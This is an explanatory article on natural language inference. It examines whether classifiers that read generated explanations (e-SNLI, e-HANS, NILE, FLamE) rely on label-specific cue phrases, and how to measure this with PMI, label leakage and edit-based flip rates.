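# Testing whether classifiers rely on label-specific cue phrases in generated explanations

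## Classifiers that read generated explanations

A text classifier assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to a piece of text. Most classifiers read only the text, but some also read explanations, which are short passages that justify one label or another. The language model that writes these passages is the *explanation generator*. The *explanation-reading classifier* is a second, often much smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) to predict a label from the text and its explanations.

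The argument for adding explanations is that labels alone teach a model rather little. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *e-SNLI* that people learn from explanations as well as from examples, while models trained only for accuracy often rely on shallow statistics. They cite a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". By 2021 there was plenty of data for training with explanations. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 datasets that pair items with explanations, many in free text.

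Explanations for the same label tend to use similar wording. If a phrase such as "we do not know" appears mostly in explanations for one label, a classifier could learn to predict that label from the phrase alone, without using the reasoning around it.

### Natural language inference

Much of the research on this problem uses the task of natural language inference. The classifier gets two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and predicts how they relate. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if neither holds.

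The best-known dataset for the task is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues describe how they built it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

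That last label depends on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, some other pets could be on a couch while these two dogs run, and hardly any pair of everyday sentences would contradict each other. Even with this convention, people disagree about the labels. Bowman and colleagues collected four extra judgments on about a tenth of their 570,000 pairs. At least three of the five people agreed on 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Agreement was weakest for the neutral label.

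Two datasets add explanations to this task, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows.

The first is e-SNLI, in which Camburu and colleagues asked crowd workers to explain the label of each SNLI pair. A worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. One premise reads "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", with the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, and the worker wrote, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." More than 6,000 people contributed, so the wording and quality vary. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and estimated the error rate at just under 10% overall and nearly 20% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason.

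The second dataset, e-HANS, has no crowd behind it. It extends HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed to catch models that judge entailment by word overlap. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge", and yet the second sentence does not follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues generated such pairs by the thousand, filling fixed sentence patterns with different nouns and verbs. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were too hard to separate here. (If the judge helped the actor, the actor may have helped the judge as well, though the sentence hints otherwise.)

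Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote 118 explanation patterns to match the sentence patterns, so that a program can produce each item and its explanation together. For the premise "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" and the hypothesis "the psychologists ran", the explanation repeats the condition and adds "we do not know whether the psychologists ran". An entailment item whose premise begins "though the president voted" gets "though suggests the president voted happened". The English is odd, but researchers using e-HANS know exactly which words in an explanation belong to the fixed pattern and which belong to the item.

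### Where the explanations come from at test time

During training, the classifier can read explanations that people wrote, but a new item comes without one. Asking a person to write it would defeat the purpose, because the people who wrote the explanations in both datasets already knew the right label, so a classifier that reads their explanations is in effect reading a hint. Zhou and Tan found that their classifier's accuracy on e-HANS rose drastically when they gave it the true explanations at test time. With generated explanations, it did worse than a classifier that read no explanations.

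So a usable system needs a generator, and the generator does not know the answer. There are two ways to cope with that.

In *explain-then-predict*, the generator reads the premise and hypothesis and writes a single explanation, and a classifier then picks the label. Camburu and colleagues introduced this method with a classifier that saw only the explanation; Zhou and Tan's classifier also sees the premise and hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues' model was about 82% accurate, compared with 84% for a model that predicted the label directly from the sentence pair and also wrote an explanation. But its explanations were correct more often. Among the correctly labelled items in a hand-checked set of 100, 64% of its explanations were correct, compared with 35% of the other model's.

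In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) doubted that this arrangement explains much. They argued that the generator must work out the correct label before it can write an explanation for it. The explanation therefore already contains the decision, and the classifier only has to recognise which kind of explanation it has received. If they are right, the generator's reasons for its choice remain hidden.

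The alternative is to generate an explanation for every possible label. In *predict-then-explain*, the generator receives each label in turn, called the explanation's *target label*, and justifies it as though it were correct. A three-label item therefore gets three explanations, at least two of them for wrong labels, and the classifier uses all three to choose a label. Kumar and Talukdar's system does this with three copies of GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, each fine-tuned on human explanations for one label. A single generator can do the same if the prompt names the label.

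Other authors use the term "predict-then-explain" differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), it means that a model commits to one label and then explains only that label. Under that definition, Kumar and Talukdar's system counts as explain-then-predict, since its final label comes after the explanations. The number of explanations is what matters for the tests described here. Explain-then-predict generates one per item, while predict-then-explain generates one per label.

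The pickup truck item is an example of what the classifier then reads. The crowd worker wrote the entailment explanation below. The other two are invented, in a style common for those labels.

| Target label | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |
| Neutral | A man can lean over a truck without resting on it, so we do not know whether he is touching it. |
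| Contradiction | A man cannot lean over a truck and touch it at the same time. |

The contradiction explanation is plainly false, but the neutral one is a fair argument, arguably better than the explanation for the correct label. Choosing the correct label would be somewhat difficult for a classifier that reasoned about all three.

### Cue phrases, content and shortcuts

The classifier might not do that work, because each explanation also contains a *cue phrase*, wording that signals the target label whatever the item is about. The cue phrases here are "implies", "we do not know" and "cannot … at the same time". Removing the words specific to the truck item leaves a *template* that includes the cue phrase, something like "we do not know whether he is ___". The *content* is the part that concerns this particular item, here the claim that someone can lean over a truck without touching it.

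Kumar and Talukdar draw much the same distinction between an explanation's form and its content. The distinction is clearer in e-HANS, where a program inserted the content words, than in e-SNLI, where the analyst has to decide where the frame ends. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that explanations of inference fall into label-specific patterns partly because of the task itself. It is hard to explain a neutral pair, for example, without saying that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so a cue phrase is not a flaw in the writing.

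A classifier may use the cue phrase as a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts labels in a dataset without the reasoning that the task is meant to require. Inference datasets had shortcuts well before anyone added explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the hypothesis, and it got 66 of 100 SNLI test labels right, even though the correct label also depends on the premise. McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test four models that had scored well on ordinary test data. The models' accuracy was mostly below 10% on items where word overlap points to the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

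When every item comes with one explanation per label, there is always a neutral explanation, so the presence of a cue phrase such as "we do not know" doesn't reveal the correct label. Kumar and Talukdar describe how a classifier could still use the phrase. It could recognise the neutral explanation by the phrase, decide from the premise and hypothesis whether neutral fits, and score the explanation accordingly. The predicted label may well be correct even though the classifier never used the explanation's argument.

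### Testing what the classifier uses

A classifier that becomes more accurate once it reads explanations may be using what they say or only how they are phrased. Either would raise accuracy, so the gain alone cannot show which is happening. Showing that a phrase goes with a label in the data is not enough either. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of the word "never" in MNLI, another large inference dataset. The odds of contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word appears, but that does not establish that a model trained on MNLI relies on it. *UNMASK* tested for reliance by editing suspect features out of the sentences, trying to preserve the meaning, and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. BERT, a widely used language model, depended on nine of ten such features, while RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, depended on six. Reliance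 on a feature therefore has to be measured on the classifier itself and cannot be inferred from the dataset alone.

Whether a classifier relies on cue phrases also affects whether anyone should present the explanations as its reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but researchers have to experiment on the model to assess faithfulness.

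The experiment is to edit the explanations at test time, without retraining anything, and count how many predictions change. A *same-label swap* replaces an explanation with one written for a different item with the same target label, so the truck item might receive a neutral explanation about puppies and sticks. *Noun/verb replacement* keeps the original template but randomly changes certain nouns and verb forms, so the edited explanation could describe a man leaning over a violin. Both edits disrupt the content but keep a signal of the target label. A *cue edit* deletes or changes the cue phrase and keeps the content, while *erasure* removes either the whole explanation or the whole item. The main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of test items whose predicted label changes after the edit. Under predict-then-explain, there is also the *generating-label change rate*. The *generating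 label* is the target label of whichever explanation produced the classifier's highest score, and it can change even when the prediction does not. If a swap changes almost no predictions, the content probably had little effect. That alone does not show that the classifier relies on the cue phrase, because a classifier that ignored its explanations entirely would also have a low flip rate.

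## How cue phrases get into explanations

The crowd workers who wrote e-SNLI's explanations relied on a small stock of sentence frames, and the stock differed by label. When Camburu and colleagues graded a sample, they found that some explanations merely repeated the premise and hypothesis with a few fixed words in between. They listed these frames so that they could find and replace the offending explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović put the length of the list at 56, including these:

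| Label | Frames on the list |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "[premise] implies [hypothesis]"; "If [premise] then [hypothesis]" |
| Neutral | "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]"; "The fact that [premise] does not imply [hypothesis]" |
| Contradiction | "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]"; "In sentence 1 [premise] while in sentence 2 [hypothesis]" |

The instructions probably encouraged cue phrases. Workers had to use the words they had highlighted and add others, because Camburu and colleagues wanted them to state a link between the keywords. The keywords change with every item, but there are a limited number of ways to write that one thing follows from another, or doesn't. The highlighting rules also depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction, but for neutral pairs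 they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Neutral explanations may therefore also differ from the others in which of the item's words they mention.

Workers' individual habits add to the repetition. With about 570,000 items and 6,325 workers, each worker wrote at least 90 explanations on average. (Camburu and colleagues give an average of 860, which does not fit their totals.) Wiegreffe and Marasović found an extreme case in CoS-E, a dataset of explained commonsense questions, where 529 items have the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", probably because of a single worker. That sentence is useless as an explanation, but it is a cue phrase only if it is associated with a particular answer.

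Camburu and colleagues cleaned up e-SNLI by measuring the edit distance between each explanation and the frames. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They flagged every explanation with a distance below 10, which was 11% of the total, and collected replacements.

The filter catches people who copied out both sentences, but it leaves most cue phrases in place. "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" is more than 20 characters shorter than the matching frame with the full premise and hypothesis filled in, so it passes the filter even though it contains "implies". Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a later analysis by Camburu and others that found the cleaned explanations still largely follow 28 label-specific templates, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment.

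### How much human explanations give away

*Label leakage* is the degree to which a reader who has not seen the item can tell from an explanation which label it argues for. Camburu and colleagues measured it by training a network to predict the label from the explanation alone. The network predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the SNLI test set, compared with about 84% for a similar network that read the premise and hypothesis but no explanation.

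That accuracy could also come from other features of the explanations. In their instructions to workers, Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", because the first makes sense by itself. The preferred version avoids the stock phrase, but a reader can still guess that the pair was neutral. The 96.83% therefore measures everything in an explanation that points to a label, and the share due to cue phrases could be much smaller.

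The facts in an explanation can fit more than one label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". A worker could also have explained the contradiction by writing that there "cannot be no person" in the park if a woman is there. This version rests on the same fact, but its wording reveals the label. The network's high accuracy suggests that most workers chose wording that revealed the label, or facts that fit only one label.

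The kind of argument also matters. *LITEX* (2025) sorts 3,108 explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning. Explanations that point out something missing from the premise mostly go with neutral, and those that point to a logical conflict mostly go with contradiction, while appeals to world knowledge are spread more evenly across the labels. But rewording an explanation can change which kind of argument it is. Under this scheme, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as a point about word meaning. An analyst trying to remove the cue phrase from the first sentence might well write the second.

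### The phrase built into e-HANS

In e-HANS, every explanation for a non-entailment item contains "not know", and no explanation for an entailment item does. The premises of non-entailment items, which later users of the dataset call neutral, leave open whether the hypothesis is true. For example, if "the psychologists ran" appears only as a condition, the reader can't tell whether they ran. Zhou and Tan's explanation patterns state this uncertainty using "not know".

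Entailment explanations have no single cue phrase like "not know". Some end in wording such as "are still the scientists", some use "suggests" and "happened", and others point out that one verb is the active form of another. A classifier would not have to learn any of these patterns, because with only two labels it could identify entailment by the absence of "not know".

Zhou and Tan also checked when a generator reproduces the phrase "we do not know." They built the generator from BERT, trained it on 1 to 16 examples of each pattern, and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar words and patterns. It wrote one explanation per item without being told the label, so writing the phrase amounted to guessing that the item was neutral. Zhou and Tan report that whenever the generator wrote the phrase, the true explanation also contained it, for a precision of 100%. But the generator often left the phrase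 out of neutral explanations, more often with unfamiliar words and still more often with unfamiliar patterns.

The perfect precision cannot be right, because some of the outputs that Zhou and Tan print contradict it. In one, the premise that the chaplains near the singer needed the author entails the hypothesis that the chaplains needed the author. The true explanation is that the chaplains near the singer "are still the chaplains". After 16 examples of each pattern, the generator instead wrote about psychologists, a musician and some strategists, and ended with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer".

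When Zhou and Tan tested unfamiliar words, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that did not belong. The figure was about 60% when the generator had first trained on e-SNLI. The generator learned to produce a complete template long before it learned what to put in it.

### Measuring a cue's association with a label

In e-SNLI nobody planted the cue phrases, so an analyst has to find them by counting. Two numbers are useful. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares how common a label is among explanations that contain a phrase with how common it is overall:

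PMI(phrase, label) = log₂ [ P(label | phrase) / P(label) ]

A PMI of 0 means the phrase is no evidence for or against the label, and a PMI of 1 means the label is twice as common as usual when the phrase is present. *Coverage* is the share of the label's explanations that contain the phrase. A phrase is most useful to a classifier when its PMI and coverage are both high.

In an invented set of 3,000 explanations, 1,000 for each label, "we do not know" occurs in 420 neutral, 20 entailment and 40 contradiction explanations, or 480 in all. Neutral explanations make up 420/480 = 0.875 of these, compared with a third of the whole set. The phrase's PMI with the neutral label is therefore log₂(0.875 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.39, and its coverage of neutral explanations is 420/1,000 = 42%. The highest possible PMI with three equally common labels is log₂ 3, about 1.58.

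In another invented example, "for all anyone can tell" occurs three times, always in neutral explanations. Its PMI is the maximum, 1.58, but its coverage is only 0.3%, and three occurrences could easily be a coincidence. A common way to correct for this is to add a constant to each count before calculating PMI. Adding 10 to the phrase's count for each of the three labels lowers its PMI to 0.24, while the same change lowers the PMI of "we do not know" only to 1.34. In e-HANS, "not know" has a coverage of 100% and, if the two labels are equally common, a PMI of 1, the maximum for two labels.

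The measured association between cues and labels depends on whether the analyst counts single words or longer phrases. Camburu and colleagues print three sample explanations, one for each label, and all three contain "implies" or "imply". The contradiction explanation begins "Holds a stick implies using hands", and the neutral one begins "Child does not imply daughter". Counting only the single word would miss much of the association, because the cue for neutral is the phrase "does not imply".

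PMI also can't distinguish a cue phrase from a content word that is correlated with a label. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that "outdoors" is most common in SNLI's entailment hypotheses and "sleeping" in its contradiction hypotheses. Explanations repeat words from the hypothesis, so these words may score high too. Someone still has to decide which high-scoring words belong to the template.

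Item words can carry a signal in newer models' explanations as well. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used simple classifiers to find words in news items, film reviews and short descriptions that predict a label, and checked whether they turned up in explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1. When the model's prediction was correct, its explanation tended to mention more words that favoured the predicted label and fewer that counted against it. (Patil calls this share of words "coverage", but it has nothing to do with stock phrases.)

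### What generators learn from human explanations

A generator trained on human explanations learns their phrases along with their other features, but the phrases seem easier to learn. One of Camburu and colleagues' generators had to explain why two people looking at medical manuals contradicts a man eating a sandwich. It used a template that suits contradiction but filled it with nonsense, writing that a person "can not be looking at a medical and a book at the same time".

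Camburu and colleagues also trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. Only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, whereas their hypothesis-only classifier labelled 66 correctly. They concluded that shortcuts help much less with explanations than with labels. This is true of correct explanations, but a generator that can guess the label, or finds it in the prompt, can choose a phrase that fits the label even if it can't complete the argument.

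Human ratings of explanations by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, show how much the two can differ. Three researchers fine-tuned two versions, Davinci and the much smaller Babbage, on 16 items per label with human-written explanations, then rated the explanations each version generated. They rated 20 items in each condition, with an agreement of 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

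They judged each explanation on three criteria. An explanation had the *correct template* if its cue phrase matched the target label, and it was *logically consistent* if it supported the item's true label. The third criterion, *validity of assumption*, required only that the explanation show some understanding of the premise.

| Generator | Dataset | Target label | Correct template | Logically consistent | Valid assumption |
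|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | e-SNLI | True | 95% | 45% | 58% |
| Davinci | e-SNLI | False | 75% | 15% | 72% |
| Davinci | e-HANS | True | 77% | 42% | 75% |
| Davinci | e-HANS | False | 61% | 25% | 73% |
| Babbage | e-SNLI | True | 73% | 28% | 62% |
| Babbage | e-SNLI | False | 71% | 3% | 53% |
| Babbage | e-HANS | True | 72% | 55% | 87% |
| Babbage | e-HANS | False | 65% | 28% | 83% |

When the target label was true, Davinci's explanations for e-SNLI nearly always had the right template, but fewer than half logically supported the label. This gap is large enough to detect with only 20 items. If the rates correspond to 19 and 9 explanations out of 20, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 76–99% and 26–66%, which do not overlap.

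The fall in logical consistency from 45% to 15% means less than it seems to, because raters judged whether an explanation supported the *true* label. Even an excellent argument for a false label would have counted as inconsistent. The template column is more informative. Davinci used the target label's phrasing in 75% of its explanations for false labels, so the phrasing usually appears whether or not the label is right.

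Babbage's explanations on e-SNLI were less logically consistent than Davinci's, but it used the templates at nearly the same rate whether the target label was true or false, so a small generator can evidently learn them well enough. On e-HANS, Babbage was logically consistent somewhat more often than Davinci (55% against 42%), though 20 items are too few to show which model was better.

Much of the phrasing comes from naming a label in the prompt. When Davinci wrote a single explanation for each example with no target label, 67% of its explanations on e-SNLI and 28% on e-HANS used the correct template. Its logical consistency was, if anything, slightly higher, at 55% on e-SNLI and 52% on e-HANS. Without a target label, Babbage's template rate dropped to 17% on e-SNLI but stayed at about 70% on e-HANS.

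### When the phrase turns up in the wrong explanation

Generators sometimes put one label's cue phrase in the explanation for another label. One e-HANS premise is "if the essayist smiled, the photojournalist avoided the programmer", with the hypothesis "the essayist smiled". The correct label is neutral, because the smile is only a condition. When prompted to justify entailment, Davinci restated the premise and added "we do not know whether the essayist smiled", a phrase that marks the neutral label. When prompted to justify neutral, it only restated the premise.

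The reverse also happens. One premise begins "since the artisans smiled" and entails the hypothesis that they smiled. Davinci gave the same explanation for both labels, that "since suggests the artisans smiled happened". In both cases the wording fits the item's true label better than the target label in the prompt.

The earlier point that a cue phrase's presence doesn't reveal the correct label when every label gets an explanation holds only if the generator always follows the prompt. When the generator departs from the prompt toward the correct label, the phrase reflects something it picked up from the premise. A classifier that relied on the phrase would then be using the generator's judgment while still ignoring the argument. But departures are not always toward the correct label, and sometimes the generator follows a prompt for the wrong one. For another entailment item, Davinci followed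 the prompt for the neutral label and wrote "we do not know" although the premise plainly stated the hypothesis.

### Newer models and instructions not to hint

Newer models can write explanations from an instruction alone, without fine-tuning. In *EVADE* (2025), language models explained every label of an inference item (almost every label for Qwen-7B), a pattern the paper considers unlikely to reflect real human disagreement. Explanations for wrong labels are therefore as easy to obtain as they were with GPT-3.

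Some researchers now tell the model to keep certain information out of its explanations, but they differ on what it should hide. *Minerva* (2026), on models for analysing cyber threats, uses a prompt that supplies the correct labels and forbids any sign that the answer was provided, such as "given the answer". The explanation must still end with the answer, so the prompt aims to hide the label's source but not the label itself.

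A low count of phrases like "supports the given label" is no evidence of low label leakage. The 2025 paper *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* found such wording in only about 50 of 10,000 generated explanations, which were then rewritten by hand. But this check would miss cue phrases such as "implies" and "we do not know".

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) tried a broader ban, which covered both the label and explicit hints at it. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama3-70B, the correct label for each item and asked for a one-sentence explanation that followed the ban. They used 840 items from e-SNLI and 750 from HealthFC, a dataset of health claims labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

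The printed outputs show that the ban can fail. For an e-SNLI entailment about a man leaning against a pay phone, two of the four models wrote that this "implies he is standing". For a HealthFC claim about masks, Llama3-70B wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", which is nearly the label itself. These samples come from one item per dataset, so they don't show how often this happens.

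On e-SNLI, the generated explanations raised the average accuracy of four fine-tuned classifiers by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the generator and prompt. The generators had access to the correct labels, including those of the test items, so leakage could account for some of that gain. Three language models that had not been trained on explanations scored 7 to 16 points lower on the same items when given the explanations. This may be because a classifier has to learn which wording goes with which label before the explanations help. Dhaini and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations conflicted with the language models' own reasoning.

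They also tried randomly chosen explanations, found that these worked worse than the real ones, and concluded that content matters. But a random explanation often argues for a different label, so swapping it in changes the cue phrase as well as the content.

Hiding the names of the labels is not a reliable fix either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced class names with codes, and explanations that merely named the class outscored every other concept-based explanation they tested. Repeating Camburu and colleagues' 2018 experiment on newer models' explanations would test the ban more directly. One classifier would be trained on explanations written under the ban and another on explanations written without it, and neither would see the items. If the ban works, the first should be much less accurate. Dhaini and colleagues do not report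 such a comparison, so their results do not show how much the instruction reduces leakage.

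## How the classifier turns explanations into a label

Under predict-then-explain, the classifier gets one explanation per label and must choose one label. Whether it can ignore the explanations depends on how it scores them. Kumar and Talukdar trained their system, NILE, on more than half a million SNLI items. Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) built their system, FLamE, from only 16 examples per label, and it scores explanations quite differently.

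### NILE: a score for each explanation

Each of NILE's three GPT-2 generators produces an explanation supporting its own label, whatever the item is. In one SNLI item labeled contradiction, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball." The entailment generator produced "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator produced "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." The neutral generator's explanation used the "just because" frame.

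The classifier is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which converts its input text into a list of numbers, written F below. Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of getting label scores from F. In the formulas, "item" means the premise and hypothesis together, and t_x is the explanation with target label x.

The *Independent* version reads one explanation at a time:

score(x) = w · F(item, t_x)

The classifier runs three times, once for each label's explanation, using the same learned weights w. Each run produces one number, which is meant to measure how valid that explanation is for the item. The classifier chooses the label whose explanation gets the highest number.

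This version cannot classify without using the explanations, because the label x enters the formula only through t_x. If F depended on the item alone, all three labels would get the same score. The training procedure turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Equal scores would give each label a probability of one third, which is no better than guessing, so training pushes the classifier to use something in the explanations.

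The *Aggregate* version also uses bad explanations as evidence. Kumar and Talukdar give the example "A dog is a cat", which is meant to support entailment but actually suggests contradiction. The classifier therefore computes two numbers for each explanation, V₁ for evidence in favour of its target label and V₂ for evidence against it:

score(entailment) = log[ exp V₁(t_ent) + exp V₂(t_con) ]

score(contradiction) = log[ exp V₁(t_con) + exp V₂(t_ent) ]

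score(neutral) = V₁(t_neu)

The logarithm of the sum is always a little above the larger of the two numbers. Suppose that for the propeller item V₁(t_con) is 1 and V₂(t_ent) is 3, because a propeller is obviously not a ball. The contradiction score is then log(e¹ + e³), or about 3.13, mostly from the absurdity of the entailment explanation. Neutral has no second term because evidence against neutral doesn't indicate which of the other two labels is right.

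Aggregate also has to use the explanations. If V₁ and V₂ depended only on the item, entailment and contradiction would always tie, and neutral would always score lowest, because its score is V₁ and theirs is log[exp V₁ + exp V₂], which is greater.

The *Append* version puts all three explanations into one text, each after the name of its label:

score(x) = w_x · F(item, t_ent, t_con, t_neu)

Unlike Independent, this design can compare the explanations with one another. But each label has its own weights, w_x, so the scores can differ even if F depends only on the item. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that with this design they cannot control whether the classifier uses the explanations.

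Some current systems leave the classifier the same freedom. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split a news claim into smaller claims and generate two competing explanations for each, one arguing that it is true and one that it is false. A single language model then reads all the explanations together and judges the original claim. The model is meant to compare how informative and sound the two sides are, but nothing in the system's structure forces it to.

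### Recognising the form and judging the item

Independent has to respond to the explanations, but it could still take the shortcut that Kumar and Talukdar warn of, using an explanation's form to identify its target label and then judging the item directly. In that case the score would be

score(x) = g(item, type of t_x)

where g is whatever function the classifier has learned. If every explanation contains its target label's cue phrase, the type of t_x is simply x, and the formula reduces to g(item, x). That is an ordinary classifier that reads the premise and hypothesis and scores each label, with the explanation as a roundabout way of naming the label.

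The design may even encourage this. Independent's input does not include the target label, so only the explanation's wording indicates to the classifier which label a score will count towards. To address this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples that pair items with the wrong explanations.

Their accuracy figures before that remedy are below. The MNLI column is for classifiers that had trained only on SNLI.

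| What the classifier reads | Version | SNLI test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item only | – | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Explanations only | Independent | 84.1% | 55.0% |
| Explanations only | Aggregate | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| Explanations only | Append | 88.1% | 61.3% |
| Item and explanations | Independent | 90.9% | 74.8% |
| Item and explanations | Aggregate | 91.1% | 75.7% |
| Item and explanations | Append | 91.1% | 77.1% |

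The classifier that received no explanations was the most accurate on both datasets. Kumar and Talukdar mainly wanted explanations that researchers could test, and their accuracy on SNLI was less than one percentage point lower.

The explanation-only rows are harder to interpret. If each generator always used its own label's cue phrase, the classifier could do no better than chance from the phrases alone. It scored 84% to 88% on SNLI, so the explanations must contain other information about the correct label. Some of that information is probably in what the explanations claim, such as the false claim that a propeller is a ball. But explanations also repeat much of the item. The contradiction explanation for the propeller item mentions the child, the propeller, the plane and the ball, so a classifier could partly reconstruct the premise and hypothesis and predict the label from those instead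 of from the argument.

### FLamE: filling in a blank

FLamE generates explanations with the fine-tuned Davinci and Babbage models whose explanations the three researchers rated (see the previous section). The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis as a question, a label such as "maybe", and then "why?". The classifier is RoBERTa-large, about 500 times smaller than Davinci.

Sixteen examples per label are too few for ordinary fine-tuning, which got RoBERTa-large to only 49.4% on e-SNLI. Zhou and colleagues therefore used pattern-exploiting training (PET), which Schick and Schütze (2020) designed for small training sets in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. RoBERTa learned language by guessing missing words, and PET turns classification into the same task. A *pattern* rewrites the item as a text with one blank, and a *verbalizer*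 assigns a word to each label. Schick and Schütze's example is "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie." The model scores "Yes" and "No" as candidates for the blank. "No" should stand for contradiction, though the paper prints the two words the other way round, apparently by mistake. With PET and no explanations, RoBERTa-large reached 78.3% on e-SNLI.

FLamE adds the explanation to the end of the pattern:

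[premise]? ___, [hypothesis] because [explanation]

The candidate words are "yes", "no" and "maybe". Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores from four variants of the pattern, which differ in whether they include quotation marks and whether "right" and "wrong" replace "yes" and "no". As in NILE's Independent version, the pattern contains the explanation but not its target label.

The classifier fills in the blank once for each explanation. During training, the correct answer is the same every time:

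L = − Σ log p(correct label | item, explanation for y′)

The sum runs over every target label y′, and p is the probability after softmax. For the truck item, the classifier should answer "yes" whether it is given the entailment explanation or the one claiming that a man can't lean over a truck and touch it at the same time. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that even a bad explanation is informative, because it may show that GPT-3 had trouble generating a good explanation for a wrong label.

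The loss can also train the classifier to ignore explanations. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label, "yes", a probability of 0.9 with the entailment explanation, 0.8 with the neutral one and 0.5 with the contradiction one. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02, and about two thirds of it comes from the contradiction explanation, which most reduced the probability of the correct label. Training can reduce that term by making the classifier better at rejecting bad arguments or by making it rely less on explanations.

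Zhou and colleagues also combined the classifier with a PET classifier that reads no explanations, to make sure that the premise and hypothesis were used. If they averaged the two sets of scores, the explanations have less influence on the result, because the second classifier's scores are the same whichever explanation is in the pattern.

### Reading the score matrix

A three-label item gives FLamE nine scores, which form a matrix with a row for each explanation and a column for each label. Write f(y, y′) for the score of label y when the pattern contains the explanation with target label y′. These are the raw scores before softmax, known as *logits*. The prediction is the column that contains the largest score in the whole matrix:

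prediction = argmax over y of [ max over y′ of f(y, y′) ]

"Argmax" means the label that gives the largest value. The generating label is the row that contains the same score:

generating label = argmax over y′ of [ max over y of f(y, y′) ]

Two invented matrices for the truck item show how differently the classifier can arrive at the same prediction. In the first, it disregards the explanations, so the rows are nearly equal:

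| Target label of the explanation | Score for entailment | Score for neutral | Score for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Contradiction | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The largest score is 4.2, so the prediction is entailment and the generating label is contradiction. The three scores for entailment are almost the same, so this result is not evidence that the contradiction explanation led the classifier to predict entailment.

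In the second matrix, the classifier uses the explanations, and the rows are clearly different:

| Target label of the explanation | Score for entailment | Score for neutral | Score for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In the second matrix, the largest score is 4.6, and both the prediction and the generating label are entailment. Each explanation raises the score of its own target label. Without the entailment explanation, the largest score would be 3.8 and the prediction would be neutral, whereas removing any one row of the first matrix would leave the prediction unchanged. But the second matrix doesn't show what the classifier uses, because the rows could differ due to the arguments or because one explanation contains "implies" and another "we do not know".

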